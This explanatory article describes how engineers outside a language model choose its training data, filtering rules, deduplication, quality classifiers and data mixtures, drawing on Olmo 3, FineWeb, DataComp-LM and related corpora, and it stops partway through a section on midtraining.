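# Externalised learning in AI: data selection, curricula and training recipes supplied by engineers

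## What the model learns and what is decided outside it

In externalised learning, which is standard in today's artificial intelligence, people or programs outside the model choose its training data, the order of examples or tasks (the curriculum), the training settings, and what counts as a good result (the objectives). During training, software automatically adjusts the model's internal numbers.

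In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) describe learning in current AI systems as "outsourced" to human experts. They call this the externalisation of learning and count it among the roadblocks to machines that learn as children do. They compare these systems with a toddler who gets a new toy and may try it out at random, copy another child, follow a parent's spoken instructions or stop and daydream about it, moving between these without anyone arranging it. In machine learning, each way of learning has its own technique and data preparation, and engineers join the techniques in a rigid sequence found by trial and error. After release, the model learns "essentially nothing" more. Users can adapt it by prompting or fine-tuning (a short extra round of training), but beyond that experts have to build a new model from new data.

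Dupoux and colleagues argue that AI lacks abilities found across the animal kingdom: selecting one's own training data, switching between ways of learning, and sensing how well one is doing. A system with all of these abilities could learn autonomously. Their claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because they do not dispute that training adjusts a model's internal numbers without human help. They argue by comparison with animals and children, and do not measure how many choices engineers make or how much a model's performance depends on those choices.

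### What training adjusts

Training adjusts numbers called weights. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning, compare them to knobs that determine the machine's output for each input. A typical system then had hundreds of millions of weights. Olmo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, comes in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published its data, code and training logs along with the weights, so outsiders can trace the choices behind it unusually well.

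A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures its error, usually as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

For each weight, an algorithm then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and moves the weight a little in the opposite direction. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, write this gradient step in the standard form:

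θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η ∇J(θ(k))

Here θ stands for all the weights, k counts the steps, J is the loss, ∇J is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 moves to 0.48. Each step uses only a small sample of the data, called a batch, so the gradient is a noisy estimate. Training repeats the step many thousands of times.

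The formula does not determine the learning rate η, the loss or the data. The learning rate and the batch size are hyperparameters, settings that someone chooses from outside. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, the learning rate rises over 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0003 and then gradually falls. The larger model's learning rate peaks at 0.0006, and its batches contain 8 million tokens instead of 4 million.

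Reinforcement learning (RL) uses a different error signal, a score that a reward function gives to the model's answer. The update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Someone has to supply the tasks and the reward function, which together form an RL environment.

Developers apply these techniques in stages. Liu and colleagues treat training as a sequence of phases, each with its own dataset and objective and each starting from the previous phase's final weights.

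- **Pretraining** is next-token prediction on a huge and varied body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3.
- **Midtraining** continues on a much smaller and more selective set, 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3, with more mathematics, code and worked reasoning. As *ReMiT* (2026) explains, the learning rate usually drops towards zero in the same period. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) likewise places the arrival of high-quality data in the phase of fast decay.
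- **Post-training** teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. It usually begins with example answers to imitate, goes on to pairs of better and worse answers, and ends with reinforcement learning.

The training recipe is the full set of choices about stages, data, objectives, settings and the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

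Training and the choice of a recipe are two nested searches. The inner loop takes a dataset D and settings s as given and looks for the weights with the lowest loss L:

θ(D, s) = the θ that minimises L(θ; D, s)

The outer loop tries different values of D and s, measures each resulting model on separate validation data, and keeps the choice with the lowest validation loss V:

choose D and s to minimise V(θ(D, s))

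Mathematicians call such a nested problem bilevel optimisation. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026) puts hyperparameter search, network architecture search and data subset selection in this class.

*Less is More* (Das, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a model with a single weight θ trains on two data sources. The first source has the loss θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0, and the second has (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at θ = 1. If the first source makes up a share w of the data and the second makes up the rest, the inner loop settles at θ = 1 − w. If the validation data match the first source, an even split gives θ = 0.5 and a validation loss of 0.125, while w = 1 brings that loss to zero. More gradient steps on θ would not correct the even split, because the inner loop has already minimised the training loss and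 takes the shares as an input.

The same example shows why the outer loop needs its own data. A model can fit either source alone without error, so choosing w by the training loss would not distinguish w = 0 from w = 1, even though w = 0 gives the worst possible validation result. *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (2025) describes this problem at full scale, where a program that sets data weights to reduce the training loss can succeed by giving all the data a weight of zero.

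Nobody runs the outer loop on a large model as the formula describes, because every trial would require a complete training run. Base training of the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days. Ettinger and colleagues therefore developed the recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer, and based many data decisions on far smaller proxy models, which they used to predict what would work at full size.

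People also define "best" for the outer loop. The Olmo 3 team assembled 43 benchmark tasks for this. An algorithm grouped the tasks by how similarly they ranked existing models, then the team set the cut-off between groups by hand and moved a few tasks it thought belonged elsewhere. When the team switched to tasks that emphasised mathematics, code or question answering, the automatic search for a data mixture (the proportions of the different sources) returned one that favoured the chosen ability.

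### From web crawl to release

Suppose a laboratory builds an English-language assistant, working roughly as the Olmo 3 team did. The table covers the model's development from the first download to release. The last column groups the decisions by three functions that Dupoux and colleagues distinguish in the control of learning: selecting input, setting losses and rewards, and switching between modes of learning.

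| Decision | Who or what makes it | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Which web crawls to use, up to what date | Engineers | Input |
| Which pages to discard | Programs check each page; engineers write the rules | Input |
| Which pages count as high quality | A small classifier scores each page; engineers pick the examples it learns from | Input |
| How much web text, code and mathematics to include | A statistical model, fitted to small test runs, proposes shares; engineers set limits and choose the benchmarks | Input |
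| What the model should predict | Engineers, mostly by convention | Loss |
| Learning rate and batch size | Engineers, from earlier models and test runs | Loss |
| The value of each weight | The gradient step | None (inner loop) |
| When pretraining ends and midtraining starts | Engineers, within a computing budget | Mode |
| What goes into midtraining | Engineers propose datasets, short runs compare them, engineers choose | Input |
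| Which example answers to imitate | People and other language models write them; engineers select | Input |
| What earns a reward | Engineers write automatic checks or choose a model as judge | Reward |
| When to stop, and which version to release | Benchmarks rank the candidates; engineers choose | Mode |
| Whether the model trains again after release | The laboratory | Mode |

Software makes most of these decisions. Rule-based filters cut the web text for Olmo 3 from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, and no person could have read more than a small fraction of them. People choose the rules and examples, and one such choice can affect billions of documents. Some decisions follow no formal procedure. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory of post-training, and of reinforcement learning in particular, is less developed, so they ran each stage several times and compared the results.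 For the stage that imitates example answers, they compared four learning rates.

The contrast with a child is sharpest in the last row. After the first release of Olmo 3, the team resumed its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 processors and published the result as Olmo 3.1. The model improved after release only because its developers started the training again.

Dupoux and colleagues take the three functions from biology, where the organism performs all of them itself. In AI, they say, researchers, engineers and students do this work. Infants select their input by looking preferentially at faces. The brain is especially plastic in certain periods of childhood, which the paper likens to a learning-rate schedule. This is one of several ways an organism changes what it optimises and how strongly. The brain also changes mode in sleep, when it shuts out most sensation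 and movement and replays memories. Machine training fits the three functions less neatly. Midtraining changes the data, the learning rate and the stage all at once, so it belongs under all three. The benchmark scores that engineers consult at each step fall under none of them. They correspond to the learner's sense of its own performance, which in an animal supplies the signals for all three kinds of control.

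### Human choices and outside choices

The phrase "outsourced to human experts" combines the question of whether a human makes the choice with the question of whether the choice happens outside the model being trained. All four combinations of answers exist.

Das and colleagues recount that developers manually raised the share of training data from sources they considered high quality for GPT-3 and PaLM, two large language models from 2020 and 2022, so people made this decision outside the model.

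Some training decisions are made by software outside the model rather than by people. In *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization*, a second network learns how much each training sample should count, and the language model trains with the weights it is given. *AI Training Manager* (2026) presents a program that monitors a training run and corrects it within fixed bounds. An AI agent that runs experiments in place of an engineer is another example.

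Some reinforcement-learning systems store their past experiences and train on them again. With a method called prioritised experience replay, the system trains most often on the experiences where its predictions were furthest off, so its own errors, rather than a person, determine what it trains on next.

Infants attend more to visual sequences of intermediate complexity than to very simple or very complex ones. In doing so, they pick their own training data. The nearest machine equivalent is a rule that a person writes in advance and the machine then applies on its own.

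That last case shows that the first question is ambiguous, since "making a choice" can mean writing the rule or applying it. Engineers wrote the rule for experience replay too, even though no engineer picks the experiences. It seems most useful to ask both who writes the rule and who applies it. Dupoux and colleagues propose a built-in controller called System M, which would let the learner apply the rules itself. A simulated evolution would produce those rules, but people would still write its fitness function and build its environments.

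Only the second question bears on autonomy. A laboratory that automates its data selection may save a lot of labour, but its model will depend on outside choices as much as before. In a new setting without its pipeline, the model is no better able to choose what to learn than one whose data people picked by hand.

### From hand-built features to hand-built pipelines

Engineers used to design much more of the model by hand. In their 2015 review, LeCun and colleagues write that for decades a pattern-recognition system needed a hand-designed feature extractor, a program that turned raw pixels or sound into measurements from which a simple classifier could learn. The classifier could not work from raw pixels directly, because two photographs of a Samoyed, a white dog, in different poses can differ more in their pixels than a photograph of a Samoyed and one of a white wolf in the same pose. Deep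 networks learn the useful features from data, layer by layer. LeCun and colleagues expected deep learning to have many more successes because it "requires very little engineering by hand".

LeCun was an author of both that sentence and the 2026 paper on outsourced learning. The two are compatible, because the sentence is about features and the paper is about data and recipes, but the optimistic view of 2015 left out the work on data and recipes. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) described such work the same year in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Drawing on experience at Google, they argued that only a tiny fraction of the code in many machine-learning systems does any learning or prediction. A mature system, they wrote, might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code" that moves data in and out. Data preparation tends to grow into what they call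 a pipeline jungle of scrapes, joins and sampling steps, and the lines of configuration can outnumber the lines of ordinary code. They also give the rule "Changing Anything Changes Everything", meaning that a change in data selection, sampling or a hyperparameter can alter the effect of everything else because the parts interact.

Sculley and colleagues offered the 5% as an illustration, not a survey result, and they were writing about commercial prediction systems, years before today's language models. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) reviews later work on business systems, which similarly finds that data, integration and operations cause more difficulty than modelling. Olmo 3 suggests that something similar holds for language models, since its developers kept most of Olmo 2's architecture and hyperparameters but built new datasets for every stage of training.

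## How raw data are filtered before training

Web pages supplied 76% of the tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues trained on 3.15 billion web documents, only about one in eighty of those they took from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots.

Other developers filter data in similar ways, and *FLUX* (2026) describes the core design of existing pipelines as largely homogeneous. One program extracts the text from each page. Others discard pages in unwanted languages, filter the rest by rules of thumb, remove duplicates and score what remains for quality. In some newer pipelines, a language model then rewrites part of the text. The table compares Olmo 3 with CuraWeb, the Chinese company Meituan's English corpus of 2 trillion tokens, which Li, Zhou and colleagues describe in *CuraWeb* (2026).

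| Step | What people decide | Documents removed, Olmo 3 | Documents removed, CuraWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Which rules, with which limits | 85%, including blocked sites and other languages | 13% |
| Exact copies | Whether to search everything at once or in parts | 67% | 78% |
| Near-copies | How similar two pages must be | 23% | 72% |
| Quality score | What counts as good, and the cut-off | None yet; pages go into 20 quality tiers | 32% |

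These shares depend on the order of the steps. CuraWeb removes exact copies first, whereas Olmo 3 removes them after applying its rules. If the crawler collected the same spam page a thousand times, most of those pages would therefore count as copies in CuraWeb, while all thousand would count as failing the rules in Olmo 3.

### Two test beds from 2024

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies often treat data curation as a trade secret. Two public projects from 2024 supplied much of the open evidence on which curation choices matter.

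FineWeb is a dataset of 15 trillion tokens that Hugging Face made from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. To compare two versions of a processing step, Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.71 billion weights that differed only in their data. They trained two models per version, with different random samples and starting weights, and averaged the scores. In all, they trained more than 70 models, using about 80,000 processor-hours.

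*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) sets up a contest that fixes the model and its settings, so entrants change only the data, which they select from a pool of 240 trillion tokens. The contest has five scales, with models from 412 million to 6.9 billion weights. Its main score, CORE, averages 22 tests and runs from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect result. The team ran 416 experiments of its own. Across ten curation methods, scores for the 6.9-billion-weight model correlated at 0.84 with scores at the smallest scale and at 0.98 with scores at the 2.8-billion scale. Engineers can therefore make many of these choices by testing on smaller models, at least within that range of sizes.

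### Extracting text and applying rules

Common Crawl offers each page as raw HTML and as ready-made text. The ready-made text keeps menus, login prompts and footers. In one example from DataComp-LM, a short newspaper list of flea markets comes with about a hundred lines of site navigation. DataComp-LM instead extracted the text from the HTML, which shrank the average page by more than half. CORE rose from 20.7 to 24.1 with one extraction program and to 24.5 with another. DataComp-LM chose the first because it ran eight times faster.

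Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) wanted enough text for very long training runs, so for *Nemotron-CC*, a corpus from the chip maker NVIDIA, they picked an extractor that yielded 28.6% more tokens of text that a classifier rated highly. Extraction can also remove whole pages. In *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus built from a Portuguese web archive, extraction reduced the collection from 3.44 billion documents to 1.65 billion.

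Next, a small classifier estimates the probability that a page is in the wanted language. FineWeb required a probability of 0.65 for English, CuraWeb 0.5 and Nemotron-CC 0.3.

The rules that follow measure simple properties of a page, such as its length or how often it repeats itself. Engineers used to write them after looking through samples. Penedo and colleagues tried something more systematic. They computed over 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of the same crawl, looked for values that were common only in the worse one, and arrived at 16 candidate rules. After test runs they kept three:

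- Discard a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation (10% of tokens).
- Discard it if at least 10% of its characters sit in duplicated lines (12% of tokens).
- Discard it if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters (4% of tokens).

Together these filters removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about one percentage point. Of the older rules, the one that drops every line without closing punctuation gave the largest individual gain on one benchmark, but the team left it out because it would have removed around 30% of the tokens.

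Filtering rules that suit ordinary prose can work poorly on other kinds of text. One common rule discards pages where letters make up less than 80% of the characters, since such pages are often garbled, but it may also discard a page of worked equations. Li, Zhou and colleagues lowered this minimum to 26%, relaxed two other limits and dropped five rules. They also exempted pages that a model had labelled as mathematics, science or code from all the rules. The old rules would have kept 12.7 billion of their 39.1 billion documents, and the new ones kept 34.2 billion. Not all of the additional text was good, since a model-based filter then removed 11 billion documents.

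### Removing copies

Many pipelines use MinHash to find near-copies without comparing every pair of pages. It reduces each page to a short list of numbers. For FineWeb, a program split each page into all its overlapping runs of five words, used a hash function to turn each run into an effectively random number, and recorded the smallest. If two pages share a fraction s of their combined runs, their smallest numbers match with probability s.

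The program did this with 112 hash functions and divided the results into 14 groups of eight. It treated two pages as copies if all eight numbers agreed in at least one group. The probability of that is

P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which comes to 5% for pages that are half alike, 77% at a similarity of 0.75 and 98.8% at 0.85. By choosing the number and size of the groups, engineers choose roughly how alike two pages must be to count as the same.

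Penedo and colleagues found that removing copies within each snapshot gave better training data than removing them across all snapshots at once, which they had assumed would work best. Removing copies across all snapshots cut 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, but a model trained on the result scored little better than one trained with the copies left in. To find out why, they took a 2013 snapshot of which the procedure had kept about a tenth. They trained one model on the kept text and another on the removed text, after taking out the copies within the removed text. The model trained on the removed text was better, and the kept text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. This is plausibly because good pages stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so the procedure, which started from the newest snapshot, removed them from the older ones and left the odd pages. Removing copies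 only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and led to much better scores.

Other results also suggest that copies do less harm than engineers had thought. A search across the whole finished DataComp-LM corpus would mark 85% of its documents as near-copies, but models trained on it do well. Ettinger and colleagues treat a high number of copies as weak evidence that a document is good. For Olmo 3, they removed copies thoroughly and later repeated the best-scoring pages.

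Some redundant pages share little wording, such as a website's salary calculators for each US state, all built on one template. Li, Zhou and colleagues look for such pages by comparing numerical summaries of their meaning, but it is hard to decide how similar two pages must be to count as duplicates. Even among the most similar pairs, 37.5% were not real duplicates, according to GPT-4o, a language model used as the judge. Requiring several matches before deleting a page lowered the error rate to 28%.

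### Training a quality classifier

A quality classifier learns from positive and negative examples. DataComp-LM used 200,000 documents of each kind. The negative examples were a random sample of web pages. Half of the positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and half from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people answer questions in simple terms. DataComp-LM used only forum threads with at least three comments and a best answer with a score of five or more, so Reddit users' votes helped define quality.

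The classifier, a simple program called fastText, learns how strongly each word and each pair of neighbouring words indicates one pile or the other. It then estimates the probability that each page in the crawl belongs to the positive pile, and the team kept the top 10%. Quality here means resemblance to the positive examples, and the choice of those examples matters a great deal. Li, Fang and colleagues varied the examples while keeping the cut-off, the model and the training settings fixed.

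| Positive examples | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |

MMLU is a set of exam questions with four options each, so guessing gives a score of 25 and the differences in that column are weak evidence. The gap of more than six points in CORE is stronger evidence. Forum answers and instructions worked clearly better than Wikipedia as examples of good text, even though Wikipedia looks like an obvious choice.

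As with the rules, one human judgement about a few sources is applied to billions of pages, and other projects can reuse it. Ettinger and colleagues reused both positive sources for Olmo 3 and added two collections of chat conversations. Su and colleagues used the finished DataComp-LM classifier as one of three in their own pipeline. They combined three because each of the two published classifiers they examined found only about 10% of the high-quality tokens.

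Su and colleagues also found that conventional filtering rules discarded 18% of the tokens a classifier rated highly, so they exempted high-scoring pages from the rules. *Fine PT-PT Web* reports a test of the same idea on Portuguese text. It saved only 0.4% more documents, and the developers went back to using rules alone at that step. The benefit of such an exemption may depend on the crawl and the rules used.

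### Moving the threshold

To build FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues wrote their judgement of educational value into instructions for a language model. Llama-3-70B-Instruct followed these instructions to score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. A page gets its second point if it touches on educational matters but is superficial or mixes them with other material. It gets a third if it is coherent and introduces key ideas from a school curriculum. The team aimed the instructions at grade-school level so that the model would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. They then trained a much smaller model to predict the scores and used it to rate the entire corpus.

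A travel blog that explains the tides in two paragraphs between hotel tips would probably score 2, and a plain school lesson on tides would score 3. A cut-off of 3 keeps only the lesson. Lowering it to 2 also keeps the blog, and increases the amount of text kept across the corpus from 1.3 trillion tokens to 5.4 trillion. Su and colleagues trained a model of 8 billion weights on each version of the corpus, with the same additional data from other sources.

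| | Cut-off 2 | Cut-off 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens kept | 5.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.7 | 48.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (general knowledge) | 25.5 | 30.0 |
| HellaSwag (how everyday scenes continue) | 75.4 | 70.7 |
| PIQA (practical physical tasks) | 79.5 | 76.4 |
| Average of ten tests | 53.2 | 53.2 |

The models have identical averages but are good at different things, so choosing between the cut-offs means deciding which abilities matter more. Penedo and colleagues chose 3 as the best compromise in their own tests. Some of the difference between the models may come from repetition, because the stricter version contains only about 0.2 trillion tokens of distinct text. Each model drew roughly 0.73 trillion tokens from the corpus under test, so the model with the stricter cut-off saw much of its text three or four times.

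The filter also changes the mix of topics and styles in ways its instructions do not specify. FineWeb-Edu has more text on history and teaching than FineWeb and less on business, law, film and travel. Penedo and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On research papers from one collection, perplexity fell from 32 for a model trained on FineWeb to 23 for one trained on FineWeb-Edu. It rose from 247 to 575 on tweets in African American English, and from 99 to 192 on a comparison set of tweets by white users. Basing the definition of quality on schoolbooks made the model much worse at predicting informal language, especially the tweets in African American English, which the FineWeb model already predicted worst.

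### When people judge the pages themselves

Li, Fang and colleagues tested whether careful human readers would choose training data better than a word-counting program. They asked 16 graduate students and professors in AI to judge about 500 pages as good or bad training material. Three people judged each page, and they agreed 71% of the time on average. The team then checked how well various automatic filters matched the majority verdict, and how good a model each filter produced.

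There was no clear relationship between how often a filter agreed with the human readers and how well the resulting model scored on CORE. The filter that agreed with them most asked a language model whether a page was suitable for training, and it led to a score of about 28.5. Several fastText filters agreed with the readers less often and led to scores above 31. The researchers suspect that human curators choose too narrow a range of text, though they did not test this. The sample was small and the models had only 1.4 billion weights, but people who know the field well could not reliably tell which pages would help.

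The team also tested whether PageRank, which scores a website by the links that point to it, could identify better text. They split the crawl into five equal parts by PageRank and trained a model on each. All five models did worse than one trained on a random sample of the whole crawl.

A filter that works well on one corpus can fail on another. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that write filters, applied the DataComp-LM method to ClimbMix, a corpus that NVIDIA had already filtered. It kept the method's positive examples and drew new negative ones from ClimbMix. A model with 1.3 billion weights trained on the resulting data scored 24.7 on CORE, against 26.1 for one trained on a random sample. The first model also had a higher loss on held-out text, but that measure favours random sampling because the held-out text came from ClimbMix too. The likely explanation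 is that earlier filters had already removed most of the junk, and a second strict selection mainly reduced variety.

### Rewriting by a model

Filtering can only select from existing pages, but in Nemotron-CC a language model with 12 billion weights also rewrote some of them. It rewrote low-scoring pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors and clutter. It turned high-scoring pages into question-and-answer pairs, condensed versions and lists of facts, producing 1.5 trillion tokens of new text from 451 billion. Engineers chose the model, wrote the prompts and decided which pages to rewrite. They did not rewrite medium-quality pages because they lacked the time and computing power.

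A model trained on a subset containing the highest-scoring pages and the question-and-answer pairs scored 59.0 on MMLU, against 53.4 for one trained on the DataComp-LM corpus. Some of the generated questions are multiple-choice, like MMLU's, so part of the gain may come from practice with the format.

A model can also clean pages without fully rewriting them. In *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation*, Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026) had language models develop cleaning instructions for eight categories of academic text from Nemotron-CC. Another model applied the instructions and cut 672 billion tokens to 504 billion. A model trained on the cleaned text averaged almost four points higher across 18 tests than one trained on the raw text. In most categories, the final instructions were mainly to remove noise and repair formatting, with little rewriting. The cleaned corpus also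 outscored DataComp-LM's by 44.1 to 42.4, but that is weaker evidence for cleaning, because the researchers had started with academic pages and several of the tests contain medical questions.

### The corpora of 2025 and 2026

DataComp-LM's corpus and FineWeb-Edu were the standard open choices of 2024. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DataComp-LM's corpus scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, using less than a sixth of the computing power. But filtering had removed around 90% of the material for both corpora, and about 80% of what remained was near-copies, so a training run of 15 trillion tokens would repeat the same text many times.

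Their successors generally keep more text and grade it more finely. Ettinger and colleagues sorted Olmo 3's web pages into 24 topics with 20 quality tiers each, which gave 480 groups to draw from. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model trained on a broad web corpus and a stricter selection of 695 billion tokens. For *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), developers adapted existing language models as filters, added a classifier for sensitive content and used another to assess each page line by line.

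It's unclear whether any of these corpora is best overall. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained models with 3 billion weights on 200 billion tokens from each of five corpora. Average test scores were 48.1 for CuraWeb, 46.3 for DataComp-LM, 45.7 for Nemotron-CC, 45.3 for the Olmo 3 corpus and 44.3 for FineWeb-Edu. Most of CuraWeb's lead over DataComp-LM came from exam questions and school mathematics. Su and colleagues had earlier trained larger models for longer and found Nemotron-CC slightly ahead of DataComp-LM, at 57.8 to 57.0. In both studies, the researchers chose the tests and their own corpus scored highest.

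### Images and speech

Language models learn by self-supervision. The training targets come from the data, such as the next word in a text or a hidden part of an image, so nobody has to label anything. Dupoux and colleagues argue that self-supervised learning still needs a dataset and a procedure that turns each sample into an input and a target. Both usually take considerable human expertise.

To train DINOv2, an image model from Meta, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) selected 142 million images from a pool of 1.2 billion web images. They mostly chose images resembling those in existing curated collections, such as ImageNet. A model trained on the same number of images drawn at random from the pool did worse on most tests. ImageNet was also used for one of the tests, so part of the advantage may come from selecting images similar to those in it. DINOv3, the 2025 successor, also used a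 curated selection of about 1.7 billion images from a pool of roughly 17 billion.

Infants gradually become better at telling apart the sounds of their own language than those of other languages. Lavechin, de Seyssel and colleagues (2022) tested whether a simple prediction algorithm would do the same. It did when they trained it on clean audiobooks, but not when they trained it on recordings of the sounds around young children, which include noise, distant speech and overlapping voices. To make it work on those recordings, the researchers had to train it only on the stretches that contained speech and push it to ignore differences between speakers, pitches and rooms. They consider it plausible that infants are born with similar tendencies. If so, infants do their own filtering, whereas engineers did it for the model.

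## How data sources are mixed and put in order

After filtering, Ettinger and colleagues had 9.3 trillion tokens of text, more than they meant to use. They then had to decide how much of each source to train Olmo 3 on, and when. They pretrained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtrained it on 100 billion. A third stage, long-context training, prepared it for inputs of up to 65,536 tokens instead of 8,192. This stage used 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger one.

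The pretraining mix had six sources.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Research papers in LaTeX format | 21 billion | 51 billion | 0.9% |
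| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |

Code and mathematics make up a much larger share of the training mix than of the available text. On average, the model was trained on the code three times and on the mathematical pages more than four times. Engineers now choose proportions like these largely by statistical search.

### Fitting a function from proportions to loss

To choose the proportion of each data source, developers train many small proxy models, each on a different random mixture, and fit a function that predicts a model's error from its mixture. A program then searches for the mixture with the lowest predicted error.

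For Olmo 3, each proxy model had 30 million weights and trained on 3 billion tokens. As a rule of thumb, the team trained five proxies for every source or topic in the comparison. It measured error in bits per byte, which is low when a model gives the correct answer a high probability. For each test task k, a program fitted a generalised linear model, in which a fixed curve g turns a weighted sum of the shares into a predicted error:

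f_k(p) = g(a_k1·p_1 + a_k2·p_2 + … + a_km·p_m)

Here p_1 to p_m are the shares of the m sources, which add up to 1, and the program estimates the coefficients a from the proxy runs. The search then minimises the average prediction over all n tasks:

minimise (f_1(p) + … + f_n(p)) / n, with p_i·T ≤ R·N_i for every source i

T is the planned length of the run in tokens, N_i is the number of tokens available from source i, and R is the maximum number of times the same text may appear in the run. The Olmo 3 team set R at roughly 4 to 7.

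Suppose a developer has two data sources, general web text and mathematics, and two tests, one of general knowledge and one of mathematics. Proxy runs with 0%, 25% and 50% mathematics give errors of 0.60, 0.77 and 0.99 on the general test. On the mathematics test, the same runs give errors of 1.20, 0.93 and 0.73. If x is the share of mathematics, the curves 0.6·eˣ and 1.2·e⁻ˣ fit these results. The average of the two curves is lowest at x = 0.35, a mixture that none of the proxy runs used. But if the planned run uses 1,000 billion tokens, only 50 billion tokens of mathematics exist, and each can be used at most four times (R = 4), then the best allowed share is 20%.

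If the developer counts the mathematical test twice, the best share without the limit rises from 35% to 69%. The Olmo 3 search similarly favoured whichever ability the team's tests emphasised. The result also depends on the shape of g. If g were a straight line, the predicted error would be lowest at one end of the range, and the search would select as much as possible of a single source.

*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) points out that choosing the proportions of data sources matches the classical mixture experiment in statistics, in which the shares of several components add up to one and a fitted surface predicts the outcome.

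Developers of language models originally set the proportions by hand. DoReMi (2023) trains a small proxy model and gives a larger share to the sources on which its loss is relatively high. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes this as minimax optimisation, in which training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss while shifting the shares towards the sources on which the model currently does worst. RegMix (2024) introduced the regression approach. Its developers trained 512 proxies, each with 1 million weights, on mixtures of 17 sources, using 1 billion tokens per proxy, and checked the predictions on models of up to 1 billion weights. RegMix assumes that the ranking of mixtures stays much the same as models grow, even if the predicted losses are inaccurate. CLIMB (2025) narrows the search in rounds and needs fewer proxies.

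*FastMix* (2026) presents a gradient-based search for data mixtures that takes nearly one GPU-hour instead of hundreds. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a search that used far more compute, training about 60 proxy models of half a billion weights on some 60 billion tokens each. That search started from a mixture designed by people, and the largest gains came on the coding and mathematics benchmarks it was optimising.

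A single fixed mixture may not suit every phase of training. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) fits the regression to the proxies' losses throughout training, not only at the end, and so predicts a different mixture for each phase. One version also adjusts the mixture during the large model's training, based on that model's losses. On a model with 1 billion weights trained on 25 billion tokens, the method beat RegMix and DoReMi across 13 tasks, and still beat RegMix with a quarter of the proxies. The adaptive version takes some account of what the model has learned, but the program that adjusts the mixture remains outside the model.

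### How the search worked for Olmo 3

The search assumes a fixed list of sources, but the Olmo 3 team kept changing its data as it worked. To avoid starting again after each change, the team used a procedure developed in *Olmix* (Chen, Lo and colleagues, 2026), which freezes the mixture found in one round of search and treats it as a single source in the next.

There were three rounds:

- The first set the shares of the main sources and of 24 web topics. The team ran it on the DataComp-LM corpus because its own web pages were not ready, and expected the preferences to carry over.
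- The second chose among programming languages. For this test, people fixed the split at 75% web text and 25% code, and the program varied only the languages within the code.
- The third added the PDFs, also divided into 24 topics, which the team finished much later than the other sources.

The search gave science, mathematics and software a far larger share of the mixture than they have on the web, and favoured Python over Java. In a test of the web topics with 1-billion-parameter models, the new mixture lowered the error by an average of 0.056 bits per byte. The error rose on 13 of 54 tasks, by at most 0.035 bits per byte.

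Within each web topic, the team also used a curve to set how many copies of each page to include, based on the page's quality score. One example curve drops the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and includes the top 5% seven times. A program calculated the curve for each topic from the topic's share, the length of the run and a maximum of seven copies, which the team had chosen through experiments.

### Midtraining and long-context training

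Ettinger and colleagues saved small, valuable datasets for midtraining because a few billion tokens would have little effect in a pretraining run of 6 trillion. They also kept question-and-answer data out of pretraining because it affects benchmark scores so strongly that it could hide the effects of other sources.

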